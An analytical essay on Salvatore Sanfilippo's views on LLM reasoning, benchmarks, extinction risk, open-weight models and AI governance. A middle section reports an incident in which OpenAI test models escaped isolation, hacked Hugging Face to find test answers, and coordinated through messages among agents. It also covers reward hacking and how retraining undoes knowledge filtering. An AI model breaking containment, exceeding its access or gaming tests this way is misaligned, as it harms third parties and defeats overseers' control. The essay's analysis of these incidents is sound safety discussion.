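### Are those who say chain of thought changed LLMs lying?

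François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, accepts that recent models can reason but thinks they are fundamentally different from earlier LLMs. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, he argued that older models retrieved and applied patterns from their training, while o3 seemed to search for a new procedure for each puzzle by writing chains of thought.

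Some people say they changed their minds about LLMs because chain of thought changed the nature of these models. antirez, without naming anyone, says "they are lying", because the architecture and the next-token target are still the same. As in his February post, he is right about the architecture but leaves out the change in training, which now aims for reward.

Chain of thought also changes what a model can compute. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer immediately can do little before it answers. One that writes 10,000 tokens first can do thousands of times as much computation and build on its intermediate results. Sanfilippo's account of chain of thought as a search is similar to Chollet's.

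Chollet could honestly treat o3 as support for his view, because months before o3 he had argued that deep learning needed to be combined with a search for programs. The charge of lying would be fairer against someone who said that no LLM could ever reason usefully and then stopped calling the successful ones LLMs. Otherwise, this is mostly a dispute about what "LLM" covers.

### ARC-AGI and move 37

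In December 2025, antirez wrote that ARC-AGI had gone from "the anti-LLM test to a validation of LLMs". He pointed to impressive scores on its second version, ARC-AGI-2, by very large models with long chains of thought. Earlier that year, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported a score of 3% for o3. Scores have risen much further since antirez wrote, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

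The third version followed a similar course. When it came out in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Mowshowitz reports, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Sanfilippo was right that these tests would not stop LLMs, but the gap between the two scores shows that the software around a model still matters a lot. OpenAI keeps its designs private, so outsiders can't confirm that Astra is an LLM in his strict sense.

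He was more guarded about whether LLMs could produce their own "move 37". AlphaGo played that move in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professionals at first took it for a mistake, and it became a symbol of a machine finding something that humans had missed. He said that LLMs could not do this yet, but asked whether it was "really impossible in the future".

Less than a year later, in November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that decades of work had brought the exponent down only to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the answer to be 2. The result is a fair match for move 37, since most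 experts had not expected it. It is harder to tell how much of it is due to reinforcement learning, which Sanfilippo had called the next big thing in AI.

Sanfilippo's own example of long-running progress was making a program faster. Some programmers doubt that this works outside toy cases, and expect the model to get stuck because compilers already optimise the code in ways that the model can't see or learn from. The matrix result counts against that, since AI found a faster method where people had been stuck for decades. But the result also proves a lower limit on the number of operations, which no amount of training can get below. A method that uses fewer operations on enormous matrices also may not run faster on a real computer.

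A model can also learn to score well without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a program that has memorised the answers to its tests runs very fast but is useless. The problem gets worse when a neural network does the checking, so DeepSeek-AI relied on fixed rules to check mathematics and code. In the last round of training for R1, it used a model trained to predict human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

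The bigger problem for Sanfilippo's argument is work that nobody can check automatically. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example and calls scaling up reinforcement learning for such tasks an open challenge. Much of science and management is also hard to check this way, as is software design, where he himself finds LLMs weakest. His argument that verifiable rewards can lead to AGI needs either good checks for this kind of work or evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to it, and his posts offer neither.

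### His sense of the pace

Sanfilippo's forecasts are scattered across several posts, and most of them are loose:

| Date | Subject | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Repetitive programming jobs | Perhaps not the best place to be "in five or ten years" |
| March 2025 | Medicine | AI could bring revolutionary advances in five years |
| March 2025 | Environment | AI might contribute significantly in 10 to 20 years |
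| August 2025 | AI in general | A plateau is "possible and very credible", and the timing is hard to guess |
| January 2026 | Programming | The complete reshaping he had thought was at least a few years off is already happening |

None of Sanfilippo's main blog posts gives a date for AGI. He comes closest when he writes that avoiding extinction is the main challenge in AI for the next 20 years, which implies that he thinks very powerful AI could arrive within that time. He also talks about AI on YouTube and X, and may have given a date there.

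Antirez's most specific predictions have been about programming, where change came sooner than he expected. In January 2026, after Claude Code had done four tasks for him in hours instead of weeks, he wrote that for most projects it no longer made sense to write the code yourself, except for fun. Two years earlier, he had suggested this would take five or ten years.

The plateau that antirez thought credible in August 2025 has not come. Even then he saw a plateau as a delay rather than the end of progress, because he expected it would probably set off a huge search for new architectures. His forecasts for medicine and the environment are for 2030 at the earliest, and they would be hard to prove wrong because he said only what AI "could" or "might" do.

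### AI as a bet

In March 2025, antirez argued for accepting the disruption from AI now, despite the uncertain timing, and said that investing in AI is "like making a bet". He thought AI had not yet advanced human knowledge in a fundamental way, apart from rare cases such as AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting how proteins fold. But he argued that the possible gains in medicine and on climate change would make today's social problems "a small price to pay".

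The bet is worth making if the probability of such gains times their value exceeds the harm from the disruption plus the probability of a catastrophe times the harm it would do. He doesn't estimate any of these quantities. The disruption is close to certain and falls on particular people, such as translators and drivers, while the uncertain gains would be spread across everyone. He asks governments to address the social problems but never asks whether the people who lose their jobs would accept the bet.

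He also called the existential risk "real, though minimal", so the last term is small. By December he regarded extinction as the central problem, which could change the sum. But after the mathematical results of late 2026, much of his complaint that AI does not advance knowledge no longer holds, although a result about matrices is still far from a medical cure.

### What replacing many workers would do to markets

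In August 2025, antirez considered what would happen if AI did not plateau and could replace a sizable share of workers. He wrote that investors were behaving like "stochastic parrots" by assuming that this technology boom would create new business opportunities because earlier ones had. He thought that companies might instead stop paying for services that their own AI could provide or build from scratch, and that overall prosperity might fall, which could push humanity towards a different and perhaps better economic system.

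Sanfilippo did not believe that a few giant companies could remain the only suppliers of intelligence. He thought that either AI would become a commodity or governments would step in before one industry dominated all the others. His January 2026 post supports the first possibility by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stayed close to one another in capability for years. He inferred that none of them had a secret that others could not match. In the same post, he said he didn't know whether companies would use AI to build more or to employ fewer programmers, and that voters should choose governments willing to support people who lose their jobs.

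Rising share prices are weaker evidence of a mistake than he suggests. They reflect the profits investors expect, not wages, so they could rise while many people lose their jobs, if the savings on wages go to shareholders. His argument is stronger for particular companies, such as those that sell software their customers could soon build for themselves. For the market as a whole, he would have to show that lost wages would reduce spending by more than companies save, which he doesn't try to do. In a Hacker News comment in January 2026, antirez said he did not care about the stock market, because the technology's value did not depend on it.

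## What he says about extinction, open models and who should decide

Sanfilippo's language about the dangers of AI grew much stronger over sixteen months. In March 2025, he called existential risks "real, though minimal". That December, he ended his reflections on the year by writing that the fundamental challenge in AI for the next 20 years was avoiding extinction. On 28 July 2026, he described himself as someone who "strongly believes AI may be very dangerous in the near future", and said that an event leading to human extinction was possible.

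These statements can all be true, since even a small chance of extinction could be the most important problem in AI. But people who think a danger is minimal don't usually warn that it may be near, so he probably came to think extinction was more likely. He gives no probability in any of these posts and has not written about the subject on his blog since July, so it is unclear how much more likely.

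Sanfilippo's December warning was a single sentence with no argument. A Hacker News reader objected, fairly, that it deserved more than that if Sanfilippo was serious. The reader also said it felt like the scare talk tech executives use to push up AI shares, and another replied that "my product will kill you" is not great marketing.

Benjamin Congdon supplied some of the missing reasons on his blog. He broadly agreed with the warning, because nobody yet knows how to align an AI smarter than humans with human values, and because competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety. He compared humanity to his kittens, which can outrun him and find hiding places he doesn't know about. If they need to see a vet, though, he can block those places and lure them into a room with no other exit. The analogy explains why a smarter opponent would be dangerous, but not why AI would become one.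 Congdon did not find loss of control particularly scary at the time, though he expected that to change within a decade.

Sanfilippo gave his own reasons seven months later, in *The real AI risk is inside the labs*.

### The essay he was answering

The dispute began with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the government not to restrict such models. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his view on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*.

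In the essay, on Anthropic's website, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. This fear applies whether or not anyone can download that AI. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will pursue goals their makers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier here because it is hard to restrict or monitor their use and nobody can withdraw them. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale copying of strong models by training others on their output, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

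Sanfilippo, who develops software for running open-weight models, agreed with parts of this but thought Amodei had misplaced the real risk.

### Accidents inside the labs

antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a frontier lab, while staff are testing a new model or because they misjudge its power. His example was an incident that OpenAI had explained a week earlier.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) says it had left off some of the safeguards its public models have, to find the limit of the test models' abilities, and had tried to isolate the test models from the internet. They reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

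OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer account from August, attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. The model's agents were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages and began to divide up the work. Training had reinforced some forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Most agents already had the expected answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

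Sanfilippo called the incident "a joke" and told readers to look at how it happened, not at the outcome. A month later, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and reported that the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters. The outcome was more serious than he thought, but the way it happened fits his prediction well. A lab has a new model before anyone else can use it, and has a reason to remove safeguards when it tests what the model can do. A day before it explained the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described another case, in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

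Supervision was also weak. One OpenAI team noticed some of the messages in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how important the messages were. Platformer wrote that OpenAI had essentially left its models "unattended for days on end".

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report dangerous events only if these happened outside structured testing. When introducing the bill, its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example, but that attack began in a structured test, so the reporting requirement may not cover it.

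None of this makes open-weight models safe, since a worse accident could follow the first. OpenAI could deactivate, encrypt and restrict access to its research model, but nobody can do that with weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The company expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

### Leaks and releases

Sanfilippo points out that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, and that one person with access and bad intentions could leak it. He considers a leak riskier than an open release, because companies test open-weight models before releasing them, and by then similar closed models have been in use for some time. The industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) also warns that attackers can breach closed models.

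The delay he relies on exists, but it is short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

A leak would therefore give the public a frontier model perhaps four to ten months before open models caught up. That could do great harm, but leaks may never happen, while companies regularly release strong open models. So Sanfilippo has a good case that one leak would be worse than one release, but a weaker case that leaks are the greater risk overall.

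Testing before release is also less reassuring for an open model. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that even if a company trains its model not to hack, anyone can download the weights and retrain it to do so. He is still neutral about open weights, partly because he expects the closed labs' lead to give about six months' warning of a dangerous model. Amodei objects that nobody can withdraw released weights. This is also true of leaked weights, but Sanfilippo doesn't answer the objection to releasing them.

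### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Sanfilippo says companies could address biological risk by training open-weight models on text that omits certain branches of science. He attributes the idea to Amodei, who said only that "there may be promising methods" for making such models safer. Sanfilippo adds that users could not easily supply the missing knowledge by giving the model documents, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window).

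The first part of this is well supported. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing the roughly 8% of documents that contained several terms linked to dangerous biology. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but scored near chance on one of two tests of knowledge about biological threats. They resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Attackers usually need no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

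Filtering gave less protection when the information was supplied in the context window. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a short passage containing the answer to each question. A project that needs background from thousands of papers would be much harder, so Sanfilippo may be right about such projects. But a model with a search tool can look up papers as it needs them, without holding them all in its context window.

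Retraining may be a bigger weakness than these results suggest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. After retraining on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. In a second version, they also interrupted pre-training at regular intervals to make the model worse at medical text. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still only about 0.01% of the number used in pre-training. Learning to predict medical prose is probably easier than learning to answer expert questions, which may explain why filtering looked much more durable in *Deep Ignorance*.

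Amodei pointed to a newer method, described in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. It stores each dangerous subject in its own group of neurons, so the developer can delete that group after training. Deletion worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers have not tried it at frontier scale, and they warn that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to remove.

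All these methods depend on developers choosing to use them. A single company could defeat the plan by releasing a capable model with the dangerous knowledge left in. Sanfilippo's case therefore depends less on filtering than on his claim that open models do not yet pose this kind of danger, which will hold only until the models become capable enough.

### Access for defenders

Sanfilippo wants AI models to keep their knowledge of computer security. He says that open-source maintainers outside the labs' special access programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while well-resourced attackers will get strong models anyway or retrain open ones. This follows from his argument in April that better models and faster access to them will decide who wins in security.

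The Hugging Face attack is a good example. OpenAI says that Hugging Face was already investigating the attack with its own open-source models when OpenAI's teams contacted it. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines. OpenAI added the company to its trusted access programme only afterwards. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

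Wide access also helps attackers. A published security fix can reveal the flaw before users have installed the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an October 2026 report which found that GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Defenders gain from wide access only if they can distribute their fixes quickly.

In biology, that may be impossible. Amodei fears that AI could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Alexander is less worried, because most bioterrorists have been incompetent and he expects small attacks to provoke a strict government response before large ones become possible. But he concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small attacks might never come. Sanfilippo's argument for access is convincing for software but not for viruses.

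### The price of slowing down

Sanfilippo also argues that slowing AI down has a hidden downside. If AI would speed up medicine, a delay means some people die who could have lived. He does not reject a slowdown, but wants people to weigh these deaths against the danger of moving too fast, such as a lab that casually sets out to enhance smallpox.

A rough calculation shows how the two compare. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a slowdown postpones this by one year. The slowdown then costs 6 million lives. Extinction would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, so the slowdown saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

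6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

This leaves out future generations, which Sanfilippo includes when he counts the benefits of medicine. Counting them on both sides would lower the threshold further. For anyone who takes extinction as seriously as he does, delayed cures are therefore a weak objection to a slowdown that works. It is harder to know whether a slowdown would work, because the most careful labs might slow down while others carried on.

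The idea had support within the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, appeared on the same day as Sanfilippo's post (Willison, 2026). In August, OpenAI itself wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead.

### China and the two worst cases

Sanfilippo calls Amodei's position on China unfair. He wishes China had the individual rights of the West, but considers Chinese history much less warlike. He also finds it unclear that China could use AGI to lock in military dominance more easily than the United States could, and he expects Chinese progress to continue whatever happens to chip exports. He concludes that either Amodei wants America to stop China by force once it has AGI, or Amodei's argument is unclear.

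Amodei also argues that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips, so export controls could preserve the lead without force. Kimi K3 shows that the lead can become small, but Amodei attributes much of China's progress to smuggled chips and copied models. He also fears governments repressing their own citizens, which a peaceful foreign policy would not prevent. Sanfilippo has a stronger point when he asks what America would do with a decisive lead, which Amodei's essay does not discuss.

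Sanfilippo says that, as far as he knows, no country that led in a technology has ever tried to make its advantage permanent. Britain is one counterexample, since it banned exports of textile machinery from the 1770s until 1843 to protect its industry. The ban did not stop other countries from industrialising, which supports his related point that technology spreads.

He worries less about governments because their worst acts need many people to go along with them. This is a real limit today, but AI could weaken it. A government with autonomous drones and automated surveillance would need fewer soldiers and police officers who could refuse orders.

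Two other cases worry him more. In one, a few individuals cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered virus. In the other, AI escapes the control of the people building it, as the network in the car does at the start of *Wohpe*. The attack on Hugging Face was a small instance of AI escaping control, and it supports his focus on the labs. Misuse by individuals fits his argument less well, because free downloads give many more people access to a capable model than a lab employs. His view that open models are the mildest risk is therefore plausible for loss of control, but doubtful for misuse once those models are capable enough in biology. He says nothing about the technical problem of alignment, which is how to build an AI that wouldn't try to escape.

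### Who should decide

Sanfilippo proposes a joint AI safety organisation with experts from all over the world, recognised by the governments of the countries with frontier labs. He wants strong common rules for safety inside the labs, and he thinks no company should decide alone whether its model is safe enough. Amodei also wants mandatory tests and says they would have to be global and include China. But Amodei proposes testing models before release, and OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Sanfilippo's rules have the considerable advantage that they would apply to such a model.

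No existing body has this role. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it belongs to one government. Several governments formed an international network of such institutes in 2024, without China. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the behaviour of the models in the Hugging Face attack, but under an arrangement with OpenAI. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a closer precedent, since its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Model weights are much easier to copy than uranium, though. Sanfilippo does not explain how his organisation would inspect a lab or what it could forbid, including whether it could block the release of an open-weight model.

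He objects most strongly to a few chief executives making "hard choices for humanity at large" without the necessary background or legitimacy. He says they got there by chance, and that having GPUs and money does not entitle them to speak for everyone. He thinks this is the first thing to fix. His objection applies to all of these executives, whether careful or reckless, including Amodei.

It grew out of an older worry. In January 2026, antirez was already "scared about the centralization", though he thought other labs could catch up with the leaders. That would help competition but make safety harder, because the accident he fears could happen at more labs, and his organisation would have more of them to watch.

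The organisation would also need the support of governments he doesn't trust. Most of the leading labs are in the United States, and in his July post he calls the American president apparently unstable and "very prone to war".
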